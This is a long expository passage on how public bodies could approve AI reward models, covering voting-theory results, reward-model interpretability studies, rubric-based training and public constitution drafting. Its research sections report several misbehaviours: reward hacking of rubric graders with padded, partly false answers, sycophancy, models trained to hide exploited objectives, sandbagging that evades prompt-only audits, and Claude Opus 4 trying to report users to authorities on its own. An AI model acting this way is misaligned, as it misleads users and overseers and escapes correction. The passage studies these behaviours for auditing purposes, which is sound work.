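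They also describe how many developers change the rule by reducing the judges' choices on each pair to a single majority verdict before training. In the ideal case, training then ranks answers by how many of these contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A wins two contests and B wins one, so A ranks first again. A committee could therefore read and approve every comparison without knowing which answer would win.

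Borda is a respectable rule, and a food charity used it openly in one of the trials described later. It favours answers that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, though critics say this rewards blandness. It also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

A more serious problem is that comparisons do not record how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 point of welfare when the information appears and the other 20% gain 10, including it raises average welfare by 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved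 that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) attributes the difficulty in ordinary voting to the same missing information, since a ballot looks the same whether the voter cares deeply or is only breaking a tie.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to give each answer a range of scores, which is wide when hidden context matters. In a small simulation, the method identified the options whose value depended on a hidden variable. A committee could use the method to find the answers worth debating, though it does not settle whose preference should win.

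### Reversals of unanimous preferences

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that training a reward model can produce scores that contradict the judges even when they all agree, if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. This violates what voting theorists call Pareto optimality, a minimal condition that every standard voting method satisfies. Training can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can represent it.

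The proof starts with three answers with two features each: A is (2, 1), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 0). Most judges add the two features, so they rank A first, then B, then C. The rest dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank the answers in the opposite order. The reward that best fits these choices puts a positive weight on the first feature and none on the second.

The next step adds a near-copy of each answer. The copy of C, called D, has features (−*e*, 2*e*), where *e* is a tiny positive number. Both groups value D at *e* and C at 0, so every judge prefers D. But the reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, which is negative for D, so C gets the higher score.

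Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the result by comparing it to a limited budget. Disagreement among the judges keeps the reward's weights from growing without limit, and training uses the available weight where it reduces error most. Pairs whose features differ widely have the most influence. Ranking C and D in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the error, because they are nearly identical.

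That also makes this reversal fairly harmless. The proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how often violations occur. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, looked for violations in a real dataset that records each annotator's choices. Their training method produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than the usual one, so such violations occur outside constructed examples. Adding a separate correction to each answer's score can remove them all, but answers outside the data have no correction. They also found a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be fixed without changing the theorem.

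A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy found similar failures for more complicated formulas and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. They treat each principle in a constitution as a voter, so the result matters to a body that approves principles. An answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can still get a higher score. They can rule this out for weighted sums in an ideal case, where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount. Even then, the scores can go against majority preferences. How pairs are chosen for judges to compare therefore deserves as much of a committee's attention as the instructions for judging them.

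Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that satisfies both conditions, so a body could ask for a rule with such guarantees. They also proved that any rule that produces a weighted sum and relies only on the majority verdict on each pair must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

### Many reward functions for the same comparisons

Even if the judges agreed on everything, their choices would not determine a single reward function. In the simplest case, adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the predicted choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied agents that take a series of actions, such as robots, and worked out how much of this ambiguity remains in various types of data, even when the data is unlimited.

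Judges who make mistakes can provide more information than perfect ones, whose choices show only which of two options is better. If judges make more errors when the options are close, developers can use the error rate to estimate how far apart the options are. This depends on the errors following the pattern the developers assume.

Much of the ambiguity does no harm, because the different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. It becomes a problem when developers collect data in one setting and use the reward in another. The judges' comparisons do not limit the score for an event that could not happen in the original setting. Demonstrations by an expert constrain the reward function even less. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and outcome Y otherwise. One reward function gives 10 points for X and none for Y, and another does the reverse. Both give the action an average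 of 5, so an expert following either would behave identically. If the action leads to X 90% of the time in the new setting, its average is 9 under the first function and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the chances change in this way, every possible average is given by some reward function that fits the demonstrations.

A body that approves a set of comparisons in effect approves every reward function that fits them. The training method and the starting model determine which of those functions it gets, and its members have probably never discussed either.

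### Rare answers that optimisation makes common

Testing the finished reward model on typical answers would narrow down what it might reward, but the language model it trains will not keep producing typical answers. Suppose that one answer in 100 is bad and that the reward model scores every bad answer above every good one. A body that reads 20 random answers has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no bad ones. It would need to read 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer.

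Now suppose the developers generate 64 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score. They keep a bad answer whenever the 64 include at least one, which happens 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). The body tested this same reward model, and all of the test results may have been accurate.

Training on the scores has a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal case, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to

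old probability × *e*^(*βr*)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the optimisation. If good answers score 0 and bad ones score 2, the share of bad answers rises from 1% to about 7% when *β* is 1, and to about 80% when *β* is 3. Approving a reward model without limiting *β* therefore leaves much of the decision to the developers. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reward models make such errors.

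Reading answers after the selection step is much more effective. In the example with 64 candidates, a sample of 20 selected answers would contain nine or ten bad ones on average. But the result applies only to the number of candidates tested. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, choosing the best of 64 yields a bad one 0.6% of the time, while choosing the best of 10,000 yields one 63% of the time.

Bachmann and colleagues propose a way to test whether a finished system respects the people it affects. They treat the system as a social choice function, which takes a question and everyone's stated preferences and returns an outcome. Testers can then count how often the system breaks a voting condition. For example, they might run a careers chatbot with and without the preferences of schools and parents. If everyone prefers the answer given without those preferences, the system is using them badly.

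Some conditions are too easy to pass. A system that ignores everyone's preferences satisfies a condition of equal treatment, and most current systems have no way to take such preferences into account. Any rate of violations also depends on the questions testers choose, so the body should review those questions too.

### Approving a procedure for revision

Because approval of one version does not cover the next, a body may prefer to approve the rules for renewing or withdrawing permission. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, set out a detailed mechanism for doing this with AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. In each period, verified people spend a special currency to support or oppose the agent. If supporters contribute amounts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, their effective support is

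*S*⁺ = (√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + …)²

The same formula gives the effective opposition, *S*⁻. The formula favours large numbers of people over large contributions. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters who give 4 units each have an effective support of 100, and a single opponent who gives 36 units has an effective opposition of 36. The supporters win, although they contributed only 20 units in total.

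Permission also requires a minimum level of support, called a quorum, and a minimum lead over the opposition. The lead needed to start the agent is at least as large as the lead needed to keep it running. In the example, with an invented quorum of 60 and required leads of 50 to start and 20 to continue, the agent starts with a lead of 64. If one supporter leaves, support falls to 64 and the lead to 28, which is enough to continue but not to start. If a second leaves, support falls to 36, below the quorum, and the agent has to stop.

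A successful vote would grant a licence for a named model, with an expiry date and a limited budget of computing power. Special hardware would enforce the limit, and an outside safety authority would set a maximum that no vote could raise. The company would also post a bond, which it would lose if the agent caused verified harm. In return, its liability would be capped at the value of the bond as long as the agent stayed within its licence. The money would go to people who suffered the harm, but only if they had paid to oppose the agent, so someone who had not foreseen the danger would get nothing.

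The mechanism relies on several demanding assumptions. Each account must belong to a different real person, because an opponent who split 36 units among nine fake accounts would raise the opposition from 36 to 324. Someone trustworthy must decide whether harm occurred, and the harm must be reversible. Chandra and colleagues consider public services such as benefits a medium fit and general-purpose chatbots a poor one, partly because nobody can define the community that should vote. They also don't solve the basic problem that a capable agent could influence the people who vote on it.

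Even with all these conditions in place, voters decide whether an agent runs and on what scale, not its objective. They could block a bad objective but not replace it, as with a veto over Cnaf's finished model.

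## Experiments on reading what a reward model rewards

A body can give informed approval to a learned objective only if its members can find out what the objective rewards. Nobody can tell this from a reward model's parameters, so members depend on tests and on explanations that researchers extract from the model. Several research groups have measured how much these methods reveal.

### Scoring every one-word answer

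A reward model can score any answer, so researchers can test it on every possible answer if the answers are short enough. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten high-ranking open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a model handles as one unit. The models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

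The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. A committee that approves the aims of training therefore can't assume that every reward model trained for those aims will be suitable. The scores also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked about the greatest thing, the models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative version of the question reversed this. Common words also tended to score too high.

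The models gave systematically low scores to references to some identity groups, including Black people, Jews and homosexuals. One Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "blacks" −9.25, close to its score for "killers". A low score for a single-token answer does not prove hostility, since "pathologist" also got −9.25. But the researchers also found the pattern when they searched for high- and low-scoring phrases of several tokens. They suspect the low scores are a side effect of training against harmful answers. If judges keep rejecting abusive answers about a group, for instance, a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of that group.

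Nobody can test full-length answers this way. With 128,000 tokens, there are already more than 16 billion possible answers of two tokens.

### The influence of the base model

One developer had trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Developers usually make a reward model by adjusting an existing language model, called the base model, to fit the judges' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated whether the base model could explain the difference.

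The researchers used lists of words that experts had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "family", concern relationships. They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten models, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The negative questions reversed the pattern. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

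Before any reward training, Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave the words, both in their original versions and in versions tuned to follow instructions. In all 21 pairs of models the researchers compared, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

Finally, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings, so any difference would come from the base. They did this with two datasets that shared no comparisons, and varied the amount of data. The difference kept appearing, and more data did not easily remove it.

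Both reward models in these experiments were trained on the same comparisons but favoured different values, so an approving body could have read every comparison without learning which values a model would favour. It should therefore also ask which base model the developers used. It could ask them to train a second reward model on a different base model, then review the answers on which the two disagree. This would help to measure how far the models differ on longer answers, which scores for single words don't show.

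### Principles inferred from the judges' choices

A preference dataset can contain tens of thousands of pairs of long answers, too many for a committee to read. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to compress such data into a short list of principles. A language model looks at each comparison separately and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. The program merges similar rules, tests how often each one favors the answer the original judge chose, and keeps the best. To check the final list, the researchers give it to an AI judge and count how often the AI's choices match the original ones.

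A high match on ordinary data proves little, because language models already share many common preferences and would often match the data even without the list. The researchers therefore reversed the choices in 648 comparisons, using half to find principles and half to test them. The AI judge matched 34% of the reversed choices without the principles and 61% with them. The list carried information about the data, but the judge still got about four in ten comparisons wrong when using it.

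Findeis and colleagues also looked for biases in about 13,000 comparisons. A rule that favoured overly long answers matched 57% of the choices in one dataset and 58% in another. In a third dataset, a rule that favoured numbered lists matched 73% of the choices it applied to, but it applied to only about one pair in eight.

A rule that matches people's choices may not be the reason for them, and different lists of rules can fit the same data equally well. This matters most when organisers use the method to describe what a group wants. In one test, 30 selected choices by people born in one region produced principles that favoured concise answers, while 80 choices by people from another region often produced principles that favoured more detail. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could choose explanations that support a prejudice. A group should at least be able to check the principles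 an analyst attributes to it.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a numerical representation of a text into separate features, many of which people can name. They found that a small number of readable features explained much of what the judges preferred. A related paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, puts the number at between five and ten for each of six widely used datasets, a list short enough for a committee to discuss in an afternoon.

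One of the datasets came from LMArena, a site where people vote on answers from competing chatbots. Movva and colleagues found that its users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Changing the labels on the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. Most bodies would probably welcome that improvement, but relabelling replaces the users' recorded choices with someone else's judgement, so it needs approval too.

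Researchers can also ask people for their reasons instead of inferring them. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected the values behind a crowd's preferences on contested questions and turned them into rubrics. Scores from these rubrics predicted human rankings outside the original data. People do not always know why they prefer an answer, but they can correct a written reason that misrepresents them.

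### Explanations of the reward model

A summary of the data can miss what a reward model inherits from its base model, so some researchers try to explain the reward model directly. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reward models at OpenAI by training a language model to write rubrics. They rewarded it when an AI judge using the rubric made the same choices as the reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the judge agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs.

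One of the best rubrics for this reward model gave high value to concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It also favoured answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. In a separate test, a reward model for web pages gave a higher score to a page with a better layout although some of its buttons were broken. A committee without technical training could recognise these faults and object to them. But the rubric disagrees with the reward model on about a quarter of the pairs, and Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether deleting a criterion would remove the behaviour from a model trained on the edited rubric.

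Researchers can also divide the inside of a reward model into features, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* does with texts. The model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has too many features for people to label by hand, so GPT-4o labels each one from samples of text that activate it. A committee that read these labels would depend on one AI system's description of another.

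Agreement with a reward model's scores is a weak test of an explanation, because a feature can accompany high scores without causing them. A stricter test is to edit the answers and score them again. For example, if the explanation is that the model favours concrete examples, adding one to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing one from the higher-scoring answer should lower it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to write explanations that pass both tests. On three reward models, 38% to 48% of these explanations passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% to 23% of those from an older method.

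The version that reached 48% also scored 92% on a measure of how well its explanations predict which answer the reward model prefers. An explanation can therefore predict the scores well and still be wrong about their cause. Some failures may be due to imprecise editing, since it is hard to change only one feature of an answer. Even so, more than half of the explanations on such a list would have failed the test that matters to a committee that wants to change the scores.

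### A reward built from Claude's constitution

Gaebler and colleagues built their reward from readable rubric items drawn from Claude's constitution, so they did not need to explain it afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items by dividing the constitution among several AI agents, which worked through it passage by passage. Each item has a definition, a scoring scale, notes for the grader and a quotation from the constitution, so a reader can check it against the source. Further rounds of AI grading and editing split items that mixed two behaviours. For example, an item on political balance became one item for left-leaning arguments and another for right-leaning ones. About 60% of the 329 items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

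The experiments used 89 items, mainly those whose scores varied enough between answers to be informative. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored a set of candidate answers on these items and ranked the answers. For each model, the researchers chose the item weights that best predicted its rankings. If *r* is an answer's weighted sum of item scores, the predicted chance that it comes first is *e*^*r* divided by the sum of *e*^*r* over all the candidates. With two candidates, this is the usual formula for training a reward model.

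To change a model's behaviour, the researchers altered a few weights, picked the candidate answer to each question that scored highest under the new weights, and trained the model to imitate those answers. In one experiment, they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. All three models then gave more conservative answers, even on topics left out of the training. The shifts covered a range about as wide as the differences between existing models. One side effect was that raising the weight on helpfulness also moved some models, especially Gemma, towards more liberal answers.

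The fitted table exposed a mistake. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which means bending a judgement to please the user, but Gemma's rankings produced a positive weight for it. In an invented example, usefulness has a weight of 1 and sycophancy a weight of 0.2. A flattering review of a poem scores 2 for usefulness and 3 for sycophancy, so its reward is 2.6. An honest review scores 2.5 for usefulness and 0 for sycophancy, so its reward is 2.5 and the flattering review wins. If a committee changed the sycophancy weight to −0.2, the flattering review's reward would fall to 1.4 and the honest one would win.

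The researchers made this kind of correction in all three models. They measured sycophancy by asking for a rating of the same text after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings, including for types of text that were not in the training data. Some of the difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

A rubric can also keep out some biases in the judges' choices. The researchers altered preference data for job recommendations so that a growing share of choices followed gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the language models they trained, while the rubric-based reward passed on little of it. The rubric's gender item records whether an answer treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so its weight can't encode a preference for the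 stereotype.

A committee could use such a table to approve the wording of the items and decide which behaviours should count for or against an answer. Gaebler and colleagues tested a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have a positive weight, and got broadly similar results. A committee could therefore fix the direction of each weight and have its size estimated from the data. For the most important conflicts, it could compare models trained with different weights and choose one based on measured helpfulness and harm.

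But each weight multiplies a score from an AI grader, here the model about to be trained, so the same item and weight could have different effects with a different model. A committee would need to see graded examples as well as the definitions, and to know how often the grader agrees with people.

Another gap is the 240 unused items, most of which the researchers left out because the behaviours rarely distinguished one answer from another in the experiments. This is a sensible way to save money in research, but an unscored item has no influence on the reward, and a behaviour that is rare in tests may matter a great deal in use. A committee that approved the full rubric could easily believe that all its protections were used in training, when some were not. Other behaviours never reached the list of 329. Deliberate underperformance, for instance, is missing because a grader can't recognise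 it from a single answer.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Gaebler and colleagues selected answers from fixed sets, so their models had little chance to discover new ways of scoring well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a model keeps producing new answers and learns from their scores. Each medical or scientific question had its own weighted list of criteria, and an AI grader decided whether an answer met each one. A panel of three stronger AI models, not used in training, checked the results.

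With a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers examined the criteria the model had just started to receive credit for. On medical questions, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. On scientific questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science.

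Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the exact claim. A committee could reduce these errors by splitting criteria that have several parts and asking for a better grader, which costs more to run.

The rubrics remained incomplete even with the better grader. In the medical experiment that used this grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

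Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a model can raise its score by adding material, some of it false, because the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they contain. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a particular fact or a warning, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. It is easier to list the facts that a good answer should include than all the ways in which an answer could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and each experiment had only one training run. The panel members are AI models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

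A committee could have read and approved every criterion in these rubrics without noticing the problem. Before training, it could check the balance between things to include and things to avoid. After training, its members could compare answers from the original and trained models without looking at the rubric. The rubric based on Claude's constitution has many items about undesirable behaviour, which may make it harder to exploit, but Gaebler and colleagues do not settle how well it would work under stronger training.

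Other researchers are looking for ways to prevent the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI grader to study when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric for long. *RubricArmor* (2026) offers a way to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. If developers use either remedy, the rubric used in training will differ from the one the committee read, so the committee should approve the remedy too.

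### Searches for planted objectives

A finished model may also have learned an aim that appears in no rubric. To test whether auditors can find such aims, researchers plant one in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective. It also cites an experiment in which auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

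Human teams are hard to find and can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and prepared 56 models for it to investigate. The models covered 14 planted behaviours, such as a hidden loyalty to one country or a habit of flattering users, with two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to reveal it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model than today's best. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every search with ten guesses. A search succeeded if any guess was right.

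With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied texts, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal workings helped in some cases but did less well overall. One tool meant to make the target more honest often led it to report faults it did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Access to a model's internals may therefore be less useful to an approving body than a large and varied set of test prompts.

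A committee that read a random sample of answers would almost certainly miss some of the behaviours. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the users it invented often claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 searches on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

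Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Behaviours that develop during normal training may be harder to find than planted ones, because this kind of planting can leave clear traces inside a model. But a more capable agent would probably make better use of the tools than Haiku, which never called the simplest version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the searches that offered it.

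These success rates affect how much a body should trust an audit that finds nothing. Suppose its members think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that further tests would rule out every false lead. An audit that finds nothing would lower that chance to about 4.5% if audits find 58% of such behaviours, but only to about 8% if they find 22%.

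## Public drafting of rules for language models, and what the text leaves open

Public drafting starts with a written text on how a language model should behave and gives people outside the company a way to contribute to it. An auditor, by contrast, looks for aims that a model has picked up without anyone writing them down. In public drafting, the developers still select and edit the contributions, and a judge, usually another AI model, decides what each line requires in a particular case.

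### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public for principles to train a chatbot on. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, the result was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The organisers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

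The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The average remaining statement therefore received at most 139 votes, from about one participant in seven.

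The software then placed participants who voted alike close together on a map and divided the map into clusters. This produced two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.

### The consensus formula

The organisers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". A statement's score is the estimated share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied across all the groups:

score = *P*(agree in group 1) × *P*(agree in group 2) × …

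A score of 1 means that everyone agrees, and a score of 0 means that at least one group has no supporters of the statement at all. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. Two invented statements with the same average support can fall on opposite sides of that line:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Average | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
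| Statement Y | 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.72 | Left out |

The calculation does not account for group size. If 65% of participants belong to group A, roughly the split in the experiment, statement Y has 90% support overall but still loses to statement X, which has 86%. The smaller group can therefore block any statement that fewer than about 72% of its members support, even if everyone in the larger group supports it. This partly addresses the concern that majorities will outvote minorities, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. People who share a disability, for example, may vote differently from each other on most other subjects and be split between the two clusters.

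A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does, because the formula counts only those who agree. The score also depends on the number of groups. With three groups instead of two, 86% support in each would give a score of 0.64.

The participants mostly agreed. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale from 0, when all votes are on one side, to 1, when they split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, the same as a statement that 80% accept and 5% reject. Some of this agreement may come from vague wording. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that legislators often find a vague law easier to pass because each of them can read it as they prefer. A formula that looks for statements everyone likes could easily favour vague ones, such as a principle in the public constitution that asks for the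 "most worthwhile" response.

### What the organisers decided

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to make many decisions. In pilots without examples, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise. The organisers therefore began the real process with 21 statements of their own, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that these statements made much difference, because there were many others and mainly the earliest voters would have seen them.

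Moderation had more effect. Using criteria set in advance, the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, and rewrote unclear statements where they could. They removed as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that such a rule did not belong in a constitution because a chatbot could not report anything. That was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date. By 2025, as He and colleagues note, Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral", although the company had not explicitly programmed it to. Participants had raised the question two years earlier, but the process had no way to save it for later consideration.

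The organisers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, in which they counted 95 separate ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two texts to be comparable and expected training to go more smoothly with a text of similar length. These are sensible reasons in an experiment, but no participant chose the number. The choice mattered, because lowering the cut-off to the median score of 0.70 would have let in half of the list.

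The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for an AI judge. "AI should be respectful", for instance, became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. Merging affects how much an idea counts. During this kind of training, a program picks a principle at random each time the judge compares answers, so an idea that appears in several principles has more influence. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times. The organisers removed repetition from the public text so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had submitted it.

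Participants voted on individual statements but never on the finished document, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted it. Majority support for each part does not guarantee majority support for the whole, as the example of the fraud model's target and threshold showed.

### The model trained on the public's text

The public constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's. It emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's text focused more on what to avoid.

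To compare the two texts, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the company model) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. This is evidence that the public's text worked at least as well as the company's on these measures. It does not show that public authorship reduces bias, since a company could have written the same principles.

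The models also handled controversial questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model seems to have refused political opinion questions more often, and its answers to them were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal. Both tendencies fit a constitution that stresses objectivity.

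Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They showed the models some principles that appeared only in the public text, and the public model tended to agree with them, but this is weak evidence that it acts on them. The researchers also left the model to resolve trade-offs between conflicting principles, such as helpfulness and safety.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

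OpenAI wrote its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, before asking the public about it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third of them were in the United States, and all of them could read English.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, which OpenAI had selected, ranked four possible answers to each one, and explained the rankings. Participants did not read the Model Spec. Researchers then had an AI model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

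The 80% measures agreement with one AI model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like, and a different model might have produced a different figure from the same text.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as the importance people attached to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method would not scale to a much larger survey.

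OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the announcement, gives the wording of one adopted change and the reasons for rejecting two other proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same three decisions.

| Subject | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
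| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The new wording allows it whatever the topic, politician or party, if it does not exploit the traits of a person or group to manipulate them |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needs more research and better safeguards |

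The adopted change clarified a rule that already allowed general political persuasion. The other two changes would have let the models do something new, and OpenAI did not adopt them although many participants supported them. Its caution was reasonable because the survey asked people to judge single answers. Someone who likes a well-tailored political message may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending out a million of them. A better process would have explained that risk to the participants and asked them again. OpenAI did not do this or check the final proposals with them.

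The company also says it is less likely to accept public changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. Rules at the top bind everyone, while users or developers can override many of those lower down. The public therefore has the best chance of changing the rules that are easiest to override.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm that the Spec's update of 12 September 2025 included several improvements based on the survey. The notes on the next three updates, up to August 2026, cover subjects such as mental health and protections for teenagers, but do not mention the process again.

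In January 2026 Hitzig and colleagues at OpenAI published the CoVal rubrics, which contain further data from the same participants. The long version has about 15,000 criteria, many of them in conflict, and the short version has at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the long version included one request to avoid religious commentary and another to include the Islamic context, but the short version left out both. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the group's dominant views.

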